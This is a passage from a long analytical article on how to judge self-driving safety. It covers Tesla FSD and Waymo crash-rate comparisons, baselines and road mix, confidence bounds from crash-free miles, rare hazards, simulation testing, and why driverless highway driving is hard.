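Tesla's best-known claims use a different comparison. In a November 2025 safety report, published before the dashboard appeared, the company claimed "7x fewer major collisions" for FSD than for the average US vehicle. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the report had so many flaws that "we can conclude nothing useful" from it about FSD's practical safety.

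Several of Koopman's objections concern the baseline. The average US car is more than 12 years old, and many cars lack safety features that every new car has. Koopman wanted FSD compared with a modern Tesla without it. By his calculation, that gave FSD an advantage of 1.8 if the rest of the analysis were sound. The dashboard's highway rates give the same ratio. Against older Teslas without active safety features, FSD had 5.9 times fewer major collisions on each group's own mix of roads and 4.4 times fewer on the older cars' mix. Changing the comparison cars affected the result far more than equalising the road mix did.

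Road mix also complicates the "US average." Tesla compared a federal estimate of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed with the miles driven by all vehicles. Because the federal crash data wasn't broken down into Tesla's highway and non-highway classes, Tesla applied the proportions from its own manually driven cars to the national rate. It acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the average, and says the comparison within its own fleet is more direct.

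Using those borrowed proportions assumes that the nation drives on the same mix of roads as Tesla owners. Manually driven Teslas do 46 percent of their miles on highways, compared with about 35 percent for all US vehicles. If Tesla and the federal government define highways the same way, and if the dashboard's rates are typical, the two baselines would average about 11 percent above the national rate when weighted by national mileage. That error would come entirely from the road mix and would make FSD look better, though it is small compared with a sevenfold claim.

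Koopman also objected that Tesla had not defined "highway" clearly. He wrote that it would be "grossly unfair" to compare FSD on interstates with people driving on rural state routes without limited access. He cited Pennsylvania figures in which state highways without limited access have 6.5 times the fatality rate of the state's turnpike. The dashboard's highway class includes only limited-access roads, which partly addresses his objection.

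A related argument of Koopman's is weaker. Tesla's baseline had about three times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them, while in federal figures the rural death rate is 1.9 times the urban one. Koopman multiplied the two ratios to get a discrepancy of 5.7. But they can both be correct, because the first compares major collisions on and off highways and the second compares deaths in rural and urban areas.

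Under the heading "Easy Miles", he argued that people use FSD where driving is simpler. He cited reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. He also argued that people who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers who live in places with better roads. The dashboard does not address either point, and they remain the best reasons to doubt that the system accounts for all of the 1.9.

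In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated some of these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The letter followed a Reuters investigation and cited claims by Tesla's leaders that FSD was "10x safer" than a human driver. The senators objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with federal counts of crashes that required a tow, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. Federal data on airbag deployments would have allowed a closer match. This is a strong criticism of Tesla's comparison with the US average, but it does not apply to the comparison with manually driven Teslas, because Tesla counted collisions the same way in both groups.

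The letter and Koopman both criticise the five-second rule. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving, uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's data would count the crash as manual driving. How often that happens is unknown. The shorter window could plausibly explain some of FSD's standardised advantage in 2025, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because it would have to have left out nearly as many FSD collisions as Tesla counted.

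They also point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Such gaps would undercount the worst crashes, which is a serious problem when comparing the data with police records. Teslas driven manually lose data in the same way, so the gaps probably affect the comparison between the two Tesla groups less.

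Koopman considered any claim based on Tesla's crash counts suspect while NHTSA was investigating possible under-reporting. Tesla says it has since worked with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for several months on an audit of the dashboard's data. The audit checks for duplicate collisions and for errors about whether a person or the software was driving. Such an audit makes the counts more believable, but it doesn't correct for drivers choosing to use the system on easier miles.

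### Waymo's adjusted benchmark

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo standardises the human crash rate to its own mix, calculating what the rate would be if people drove where its cars drive. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights the human rate in each small area of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. This method avoids estimating a separate and perhaps unreliable Waymo crash rate for every area, because it needs only Waymo's total crashes.

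On that basis, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The reduction was also 82 percent for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95 percent for those that caused serious injury or death. The injury benchmark includes an upward correction for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The airbag benchmark has no such correction, which suggests that the result does not depend on it.

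Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles all vehicles drove makes human drivers look safer than they are. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the lower number would make its risk relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high.

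Adjusting for road mix made Tesla's advantage smaller, but the same kind of adjustment makes Waymo's larger. Waymo's taxis work in dense districts, and the share of their driving done overnight is four times that of human drivers. Using Waymo's data up to September 2025, Scanlon and colleagues estimated that people who drove at the same places and times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of drivers overall. They found that Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than this adjusted benchmark. The reduction would have been roughly 69 to 75 percent without the adjustment.

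A combined figure for several cities depends on how the miles are divided among them. In San Francisco, the injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and Waymo's reduction is 90 percent, while in Phoenix they are 1.95 and 71 percent. If the company shifted miles from San Francisco to Phoenix, its combined reduction would fall even if the cars drove exactly as before. Rates vary even more across the country, and Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Comparing a company with the national average would therefore greatly overstate its safety in Boston and greatly understate it in Memphis.

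Waymo excludes freeways from its main comparison with human drivers because it has driven too few miles on them to draw statistical conclusions. Leaving out both Waymo's and people's freeway miles keeps the comparison fair. Across 50 large urban areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times that on freeways, so a benchmark that included people's freeway miles would be unrealistically low for a fleet on city streets. Because freeways are excluded, the 82 percent figure is not evidence about safety on them.

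The figure is also no evidence about rural roads, because standardising needs a crash rate for every type of road in the common mix, and a fleet that has never driven on a type of road has no rate to enter. Cars that leave the road or meet oncoming traffic account for a large share of rural road deaths. Waymo's results for these kinds of crash come mostly from driving at city speeds, on streets with kerbs and lighting. It had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, where 54 were expected from the human benchmark. For head-on crashes it had nine against an expected 13, a difference that could be chance.

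The method has other limits. Snow is rare in the cities concerned, and the benchmark on Waymo's public page uses annual traffic averages, so it cannot adjust for time of day as Scanlon and colleagues did. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on what claims such evidence can support, makes the general point that even per-mile comparisons are only as good as the match in geography, operating conditions and operational design domain.

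Outside researchers have confirmed the main result in a smaller sample. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer with injuries. The results varied widely by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

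The institute could not repeat the exercise for Waymo's competitors, because no other driverless company had published its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) described a similar problem with supervised systems, where researchers without independent figures have to use whatever crash rates the manufacturers volunteer. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require every company to report mileage, road type and operating conditions, which would let outsiders calculate standardised rates.

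Until then, researchers can compare only the kinds of crashes each group has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars and human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. This method needs no mileage data and can show that a fleet has an unusually small share of, say, intersection crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

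## Why smooth miles say little about rare events

A fleet that has never crashed on a type of road has an observed crash rate of zero there. Its true rate must be higher, because no vehicle can drive forever without crashing, but the distance driven puts an upper limit on it. That limit is useful for common events such as minor collisions, but much less useful for deaths, which are rare. It doesn't apply to types of road where the fleet hasn't driven.

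### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet crashes at a steady average rate of r per mile, and one crash does not make another more likely. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set that chance to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After n miles with no event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. A fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without an event. A million event-free miles therefore rule out rates above about three per million miles. One crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, three crashes raise it to 7.8, and nine raise it to 15.7.

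A short record without collisions is weak evidence of safety. Tesla reports that its engineers drove about a million miles in Europe with FSD on and saw no collisions "due to FSD performance". Only 60,000 of those miles were on local access roads, which gives an upper bound of 50 collisions per million miles on those roads. Customers driving their Teslas manually on such roads in Europe had 2.5 collisions per million miles, major and minor combined. Over all the engineers' FSD miles, those customers would have had about one collision, so a driver no safer than them would have had roughly a one in three chance of having none. Tesla's test staff also drove nearly two million miles manually without a collision.

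A count of zero is also meaningless if the car can't record the event. Tesla's tables show no minor collisions in 70 million highway miles for its older cars without active safety features, and give an upper limit of 0.053 collisions per million miles. FSD's rate on the same class of road was 0.400. The older cars look far safer only because they don't log minor collisions.

### The miles needed to show a low death rate

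In 2016, two researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to deaths. Crashes in the US then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

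Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. The margin of error depends on the number of deaths, and a 20 percent margin requires about 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, would be needed, depending on the outcome and the comparison. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

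Waymo has since nearly reached the lower end of that range, with 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 compared with the 275 million in the RAND calculation. But the RAND figure applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo has ample mileage for assessing injury crashes, since human drivers would have had about 1,000 of them over the same distance at the benchmark rate Waymo uses. Aurora's 440,000 driverless truck miles are far too few to assess its death rate. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on that rate would be more than 1,000 times the death rate on US interstates.

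Tesla owners have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD, but always with a person supervising. The company also publishes counts of airbag deployments but not deaths. Tesla acknowledges that federal fatality records include some crashes that deploy no airbag or are difficult for a car to detect, so its count of major collisions could miss some fatal crashes.

Kalra and Paddock expected the fleets of 2016 to need tens or hundreds of years to drive the required miles. That estimate did not hold once companies put their systems into service. *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor* (Hesse, 2026) reports that more than 70,000 drivers in five European countries cover over a million kilometres a day with FSD. At that pace they would reach 275 million miles in about 15 months. The conclusion that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release has held up better, because most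 of these miles came from customers and passengers already using the systems.

### Tesla's highway record in Europe

Tesla's first European figures show how much a clean record can establish and how soon it can end. The company has published three sets of counts since the Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026. *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* (Vasquez) gives the June counts, which cover only the Netherlands. *Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) and *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) give the July and August counts, which also include Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania. The last two columns of the table below show collisions per million kilometres, calculated from those counts. The manual drivers again had active safety features on.

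| Data up to | Road | FSD distance (million km) | FSD collisions | FSD 95% upper bound | Manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Highway | 16.6 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.208 |
| 5 June | Other | 7.0 | 3 | 1.108 | 0.713 |
| 26 July | Highway | 41.9 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.205 |
| 26 July | Other | 23.8 | 6 | 0.498 | 0.715 |
| 24 August | Highway | 65.5 | 3 | 0.118 | 0.237 |
| 24 August | Other | 36.6 | 9 | 0.429 | 0.683 |

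In the July highway result, manual drivers had 88 collisions in 429.3 million km. At that rate, the FSD cars would have had between eight and nine in 41.9 million km, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 5,000. FSD with a person watching therefore almost certainly had a lower collision rate on these highways than manual driving did.

The size of the difference is less certain. The upper bound supports a rate at least 2.9 times lower, while *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) reports Tesla's claim of 8.5 times. FSD had no collisions, so a ratio can't be calculated, but assuming one collision gives about 8.5.

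Over the next four weeks, FSD cars had three highway collisions in 23.6 million km, or 0.127 per million km, well above July's upper bound of 0.072. With only three collisions, the increase could be due to chance, and the August upper bound is still only half the manual rate. The data therefore still show that FSD collided less often, but a prediction of no highway collisions based on July's zero would have been wrong within a month. Tesla's advantage over all roads fell from 5.2 to 4.1, and it is about 3.1 when both groups are standardised to the manual drivers' road mix.

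Off the highways, the June figures included too few collisions to show a difference. FSD had three in 7 million km, a lower rate than manual driving, but a fleet with the manual rate would have had three or fewer over that distance about a quarter of the time. By August, FSD had nine collisions in 36.6 million km, against 490 in 717.6 million km of manual driving. Those figures support a real advantage for FSD on these roads too, with a manual collision rate at least 1.6 times as high. But the "Other" category covers everything from Amsterdam's streets to country lanes, so there is no separate figure for rural roads.

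Between the July and August reports, manual drivers added 49 highway collisions in 148.8 million km, a rate 60 percent higher than before and too large a rise to attribute to chance. Their rate fell on other roads and hardly changed overall. Holiday traffic could have made highways riskier, or Tesla could have reclassified some collisions on other roads as highway collisions. If Tesla did reclassify them, the July highway comparison was less reliable than its arithmetic suggests.

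All such bounds assume that nothing important changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange on the RAND calculation in which Lorenzo Strigini describes the assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used", including the environment and the pattern of driving. Tesla's European counts run from April to August, so they cannot show whether the concerns about FSD on icy roads that Vasquez says Nordic officials had raised are justified. A software update can also make the assumption false.

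### Who counted, and what counted as a collision

All these counts come from Tesla. Alvarez writes that Reuters independently verified the August figures, but the wire report on the site of WDEZ, a US radio station, attributes them to the company. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, checked Tesla's data before approving the system and now requires monthly reports instead of annual ones. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* states that cars with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands by mid-June "without any relevant incidents". Tesla had reported three collisions in nearly the same distance, so RDW evidently does not consider every collision relevant.

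The published counts do not give the severity of the collisions. Vasquez writes that Tesla includes every parking-lot scrape, which conflicts with Tesla's 8 km/h threshold for minor collisions. The new counts probably include minor collisions as well as major ones, because the manual highway rate of 0.205 is nearly three times the rate of major collisions that Tesla reports for manual driving on European highways in 2025.

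A distance long enough to compare collision rates can be too short to compare death rates. If nobody died in those 41.9 million highway kilometres, the upper bound on the death rate is 72 per billion km. Vasquez puts the Dutch death rate on all roads at about 4.8 per billion km. The July record is therefore good evidence that collisions were less common with FSD, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths.

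Small numbers are even more misleading when they come from the best-looking part of a record. Matta's *150 vs. 1* reports one FSD collision in 9.5 million km on non-highway roads in Belgium, against 150 in 146.9 million km of manual driving. The FSD rate is 9.6 times lower, but one more collision would have halved that ratio, and the data support only about a twofold advantage with 95 percent confidence. Belgium also had the most favorable result of several countries. Without Belgium, the August totals show roughly eight FSD collisions in 27 million km, about half the manual rate.

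### Many rare hazards can add up to a large risk

Collisions have many causes, although the discussion so far has treated them as a single kind of event with a single rate. How risk is spread among those causes determines how much a developer can learn from driving. Koopman has argued that much of the risk may come from a long tail of many situations that are each very rare but together are fairly common.

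Suppose 10,000 kinds of hazard each turn up once in 100 million miles. A car meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. If one encounter in 100 ends in a crash, these hazards together cause a crash every million miles, which is worse than the manual Teslas' rate of major collisions. A test fleet that drives a million miles will meet about 100 of these hazards, nearly all of different kinds. If its engineers fixed every problem they found, they would remove only about 1 percent of the risk from these hazards.

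Now suppose the same risk comes from just ten kinds of hazard, each turning up once in 100,000 miles. In a million miles the fleet will meet each about ten times, and fixing them removes almost all the risk. Both fleets would have the same crash rate before the fixes, so the rate alone is not enough to tell how much work remains.

We need data to know whether the real tail is this heavy. FSD's major collision rate on urban collectors fell 43 percent, which suggests that common, fixable problems had still made up a good part of its risk there. If Koopman is right about the remaining problems, that kind of improvement should slow once the common ones are fixed.

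Rarity also makes learning harder. In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that safety-critical events are so scarce in driving data that a learning system gets very little useful information from each mile. FSD had one major collision every 8.5 million highway miles in 2025. At 60 mph that is about 142,000 hours of driving, so if the critical part of a crash lasts ten seconds, it makes up one part in 51 million of the recording. More ordinary driving adds data without changing that proportion. A developer can ease the problem by searching the recordings for near misses and training on those, but this requires a way to recognise them.

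Near misses can also partly make up for the shortage of crashes when measuring safety. By August, Tesla reported 13.8 times fewer automatic emergency braking events with FSD than in manual driving in Europe. Vasquez suggests that such measures may matter more than collision counts, because they draw on thousands of small events. The braking ratio was also steadier, at 14.9 in June, 13.4 in July and 13.8 in August, while the collision ratio went from 3.5 to 5.2 to 4.1.

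But in those three reports the braking ratio was 2.6 to 4.3 times the collision ratio, so using it to predict crashes would exaggerate the safety benefit. FSD may brake earlier and more gently in situations it recognises, which would greatly reduce emergency braking but wouldn't help with a hazard it fails to detect.

### Estimating what a fleet has not seen

Engineers can use a log of past driving to estimate how much is missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method during their wartime codebreaking. If a log contains N situations, and N₁ of them are of a kind that appears exactly once, the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is about N₁/N.

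If we remove one situation from the log, the rest of the log will contain another of the same kind unless that kind appeared only once. N₁/N is therefore the share of logged situations that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the next situation should be about as likely to be new.

The invented figures below apply this to a fleet that has driven mostly on highways.

| Log | Situations recorded | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next is new |
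|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Highways, after ten times the distance | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% |
| Country lanes | 500 | 60 | 12% |

Driving ten times as far on highways cuts the chance of a surprise there by three quarters. The chance on the lanes is still 12 percent because the lane log has not changed. Combining the two logs would hide this difference. If no kind of situation appears in both, the combined log has 110 kinds seen once among 100,500 situations, which gives a 0.11 percent chance of a surprise. That figure is right for a fleet that keeps spending nearly all its time on highways, but about 100 times too low for a car that turns onto a lane.

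Some situations occur on both kinds of road. If ten of the 60 kinds seen only once on the lanes had already appeared in the highway log, such as a mattress in the road or a loose dog, the chance of meeting something new to the fleet would fall from 12 to 10 percent. More highway driving might uncover a few more shared kinds, but never those that need a blind bend, a field gate or an oncoming car on a single-track road.

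The estimate depends on how finely an engineer sorts situations, since "animal in road" is one kind while "sheep", "deer" and "horse with rider" are three. Situations also come in clusters, so seven entries from a car that passes the same flock every morning for a week provide less information than seven unrelated encounters. And a system that slows down for anything it does not recognise can cope with many situations it has never seen, so the share it mishandles can be lower than the 12 percent that are new.

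### Simulation and deliberate tests

Developers have a good reply to all this, which is that they need not wait for rare events to happen. They can create them in a simulator or on a test track, or pick out roads where difficult situations are common. A system's crash rate is the sum, over every kind of situation, of two numbers multiplied together:

crash rate = sum of (encounters per mile × share of encounters that end in a crash)

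Ordinary driving measures both how often a situation occurs and how often the car fails in it, but this is very slow when the situation is rare. A simulator can measure the failure rate directly by running the same situation thousands of times. Engineers then multiply that rate by how often the situation occurs on real roads, so that a hazard staged often in simulation isn't counted as common.

Feng, Liu and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the simulated traffic around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments when they mattered most. They reported that this made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At the top of that range, 8,800 test miles would replace 880 million.

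A design also needs fewer clean miles if earlier evidence supports it. A message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread describes reworking the RAND problem to find how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure from their tests that a system has 0.05 collisions per million km, but see a 10 percent chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to 0.3. After 10 million clean km, the chance of the fault drops below 1 percent. Under the rule of three alone, the same distance would only just exclude a rate of 0.3 at the 95 percent confidence level. The gain from earlier evidence depends on the engineers' initial 90 percent confidence being justified.

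Tesla used deliberate sampling on real roads when it tested FSD in six European cities. Its staff chose routes with many roundabouts, cyclists, trams and awkward junctions, and drove them 611 times between June and November 2025. Tesla says it had not trained the system on these routes. It counts more than 230,000 separate tests, and FSD passed a test if the safety driver did not have to take over. The pass rate was 99 percent, with no safety-critical events.

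The routes total only about 23,000 km, so an ordinary fleet would have needed far longer to collect as many difficult encounters. The tests also revealed specific weaknesses, with failure rates of about 7 percent at stop signs and in avoiding bus lanes, compared with 0.3 percent at crosswalks. These separate rates are much more useful to an engineer than a single collision rate.

A system with a 99 percent pass rate is still far from driving without a person. At about ten tests per kilometre, that rate means up to one intervention every 10 km, or fewer if a single takeover counted as several failed tests. The absence of safety-critical events doesn't show that the crash rate is low either. By the rule of three, after 23,000 km with no events, the true rate could still be as high as 131 per million km, nearly 200 times the rate at which manual drivers collided off the highway. The two rates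 are not directly comparable, because the routes were harder than normal driving and a safety driver was ready to step in, but the gap shows that the absence of events adds little to the evidence from the pass rates.

Neither kind of test can include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Such a hazard has no entry in the sum above, so it adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, however dangerous it is. Tesla's list of scenarios includes dike roads, which are narrow raised roads in the Dutch countryside where drivers have to negotiate with oncoming traffic. Someone had to know these roads were a problem before Tesla could test for them. The company's summary of results doesn't include a separate pass rate for them.

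A simulator can vary a known situation in millions of ways, such as by changing the speed of a tractor or the width of a gap, and some of those variations will surprise its designers. But engineers still need real driving to learn which situations occur, how often each arises and how other people behave in them. If they built their list of situations from highway recordings, more simulation would test the system more thoroughly on highways but would not add the country-lane situations missing from the list. They could estimate how many are missing by recording driving on country lanes and counting the situations that appear only once.

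## Why highways are hard for a car with no driver

Highways have low crash rates, and a self-driving car can drive on them well with a person watching. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) reports that Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, could already do this in 2013 with an employee supervising. Driverless freeway rides did not open to the public until 12 years later. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025), called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" at scale without a human backup.

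Ordinary highway driving is simple, but the rare emergencies happen at high speed, and a car that stops to avoid a hazard can become a hazard itself. Highway miles driven under human supervision are therefore limited evidence that a car is ready to drive itself on highways or on rural roads.

### Stopping from highway speed

A car travels some distance before its brakes come on, and more while they slow it down:

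stopping distance = (v × t) + v² ÷ 2a

In this formula, v is the speed in metres per second, t is the reaction time in seconds and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The second part comes from the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². Brakes that slow a car of mass m at a steady rate a exert a force of m × a, so over a distance d they remove m × a × d of energy. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy gives d = v² ÷ 2a, and the mass cancels out.

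The table below assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and firm braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road. The last row halves the braking to represent a slippery road. The last column gives the angle that an object 20 cm high spans in the car's view when the car must start reacting to it.

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Total | Angle of a 20 cm object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 16 m | 23 m | 0.50° |
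| 80 km/h | 11 m | 41 m | 52 m | 0.22° |
| 120 km/h | 17 m | 93 m | 109 m | 0.10° |
| 120 km/h, slippery | 17 m | 185 m | 202 m | 0.06° |

At 120 km/h a car is going 2.4 times as fast as at 50 km/h, but it needs nearly five times the distance to stop, about 109 m instead of 23 m. It therefore has to detect obstacles from much farther away. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, or 32 per degree, an object 20 cm high would be about 16 pixels high in its image at 23 m but only about three at 109 m. A longer lens would enlarge the object but narrow the view. A laser scanner with beams 0.1 degrees apart vertically would hit the object at 109 m with only one or two beams.

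If the car is travelling at 120 km/h and first detects the object at 80 m instead of 109 m, it will still be doing about 67 km/h when it reaches the object. Engineers could make the system brake at the first faint sign of an obstacle, but it would then sometimes brake hard for a shadow or a patch of new asphalt, with traffic close behind. If the system instead waits for a clearer image, the car travels another 33 m each second.

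### Debris and stopped vehicles

Road debris contributed to an estimated average of 53,287 police-reported crashes, 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year in the US from 2018 to 2023, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). National databases do not identify debris reliably, so the researchers read 901 Michigan police reports of crashes that might have involved it. They then applied the shares that did involve debris to similar crashes nationwide. The estimate covers all kinds of road and gives no separate rate for highways.

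Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or one such crash every 60 million miles, so a test fleet could drive a long way without one. The objects also vary widely. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, were involved in 29 percent of the confirmed Michigan crashes, and fallen cargo, including sofas, mattresses, kayaks and barbecue grills, in 19 percent. A system that could avoid only the objects it was trained to identify would fail to avoid some of these, so it also needs a general way to detect anything sticking up from the road.

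Steering around debris is also dangerous. Crashes that happened after a driver avoided an object made up 11 percent of debris crashes but accounted for 49 percent of the deaths. Per crash, that is nearly eight times as many deaths as when debris and a vehicle collided. The ratio doesn't prove that hitting the object is safer, because drivers who swerve successfully don't appear in the police records. But besides detecting the object, a driverless car needs to know whether the next lane is free and whether it can change direction without losing control.

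Research on detecting small obstacles has made progress. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites a 2022 study by Ramaiah and Kundu, whose system used two cameras to detect small, stationary debris with 90 percent accuracy. An object appears in a slightly different position in each camera's image, and the size of that shift gives its distance. The shift shrinks as the object gets further away, so the method is weakest at the long range a highway requires. A car can check for an object repeatedly as it approaches, which could raise the overall detection rate well above 90 percent unless the misses all have the same cause, such as a dark tyre on dark asphalt.

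In a widely shared video from September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts tried to cross the United States from San Diego using FSD. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a large piece of metal on the highway, damaging the suspension. The passenger had spotted the metal several seconds earlier, but the driver did not react in time. One incident doesn't show how often FSD misses debris, but it does show that a supervisor is an unreliable safeguard when the car has been driving smoothly.

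Large objects can cause trouble too. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles where emergency crews were working. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares or cones. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA also began investigating Ford's BlueCruise in 2024, after two night-time highway crashes into stationary cars killed three people.

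Older cruise-control radar helps explain such failures. It measured speed well but height poorly, so a stopped fire engine could look much like an overhead sign. To prevent constant false braking, many designers made their systems ignore most stationary objects. That was defensible with an attentive driver but would be unacceptable in a car with no driver.

### The Dongchedi highway test

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi published a test that staged hazards of this kind on purpose. It closed a section of real highway and ran 36 cars with driver assistance switched on, at around 120 km/h according to Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests*. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes six scenarios:

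1. The car ahead suddenly changes lanes and reveals a stopped car, with traffic blocking the lane to the left.
2. A construction zone closes the lane with little warning.
3. At night, a construction zone forces a merge beside a parked truck that juts into the open lane.
4. At night, an unlit car stands across two lanes as if it had just crashed.
5. A vehicle joins from a ramp and cuts straight across to the left lane.
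6. A model of a wild boar darts across the road.

Most cars did badly or only moderately well in every scenario. Two Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, did best, each passing five of the six scenarios. The Model X was the only car to avoid the boar, but it drove into a well-marked construction zone. Some cars steered towards an occupied lane before braking and lost distance they needed. A Leapmotor C10 ran into the back of a truck at night even though it had a laser scanner.

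In the first scenario, a crash can be unavoidable by the time the hazard appears. A car following two seconds behind another at 120 km/h has a gap of 67 m. If the leading car swerves around a stopped car at the last moment, the follower needs 109 m to stop but has only about 67 m, so it hits the stopped car at about 81 km/h. Even emergency braking at 9 m/s² would take 78 m. The follower would have had to leave a longer gap, and Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely. Months of smooth highway driving would not have revealed the problem, because a short gap causes no trouble until the car in front moves aside and exposes something stationary.

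The ranking of the cars is much less certain than their general weakness. Aito's top model, the M9, passed three of six scenarios, the M8 one of six and the cheaper M7 two of five. The two Teslas failed different scenarios, although as far as Electrek could tell they had the same system. Their ten passes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true pass rate from about 52 to 98 percent, even if all 12 attempts had been equally difficult. Running each car through the same scenario several times would have shown how much of the variation was luck.

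Reports also disagree on the number of runs. The headline figure of 216 is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, but some cars were too damaged to continue, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts 183 highway tests and says the state broadcaster CCTV took part.

After public criticism, Dongchedi said the results applied only to those specific scenarios and did not represent the systems' overall ability, according to Bridging News. That caveat is fair, because staged hazards can't show how often the systems would crash in ordinary driving. The test also didn't include human drivers for comparison, and some of them would surely have hit the boar too.

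### Why stopping is not always safe

A driverless car that cannot handle a situation in town can usually slow down and stop. At 50 km/h, a driver behind it who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs only 37 m to stop. At 120 km/h, the same driver needs 143 m and may see the stopped car much later if a truck is in between. A driverless car that stops in a highway lane therefore puts everyone behind it in Dongchedi's fourth scenario.

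The shoulder is a better place to stop, as the Hacker News post in favour of highway-only cars pointed out. But the car has to reach it first, perhaps by crossing several lanes of fast traffic with the fault that is forcing it to stop. Construction crews often close the shoulder, and some bridges and tunnels have none. A driverless highway car therefore needs sensors, computers and steering that still work well enough to keep it driving for a while after something breaks. A supervised car can hand control to the driver instead.

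### Waymo's route to the freeway

Keeping Waymo's taxis off freeways could make trips much slower. In 2023, according to Lee, a YouTuber raced a Waymo taxi against a Tesla across 21 miles of the Phoenix area. The Tesla used Interstate 10 and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo took nearly 55 minutes on city streets.

The stopping distances may explain why the company accepted that handicap. A city taxi encounters awkward situations far more often than a highway car does, but it has more time to deal with them and can usually stop safely. Engineers can also find faults sooner when problems are frequent and mild. Waymo could gather evidence about injury crashes on city streets within a few years, but the most important freeway events are rarer and leave less room for a mistake.

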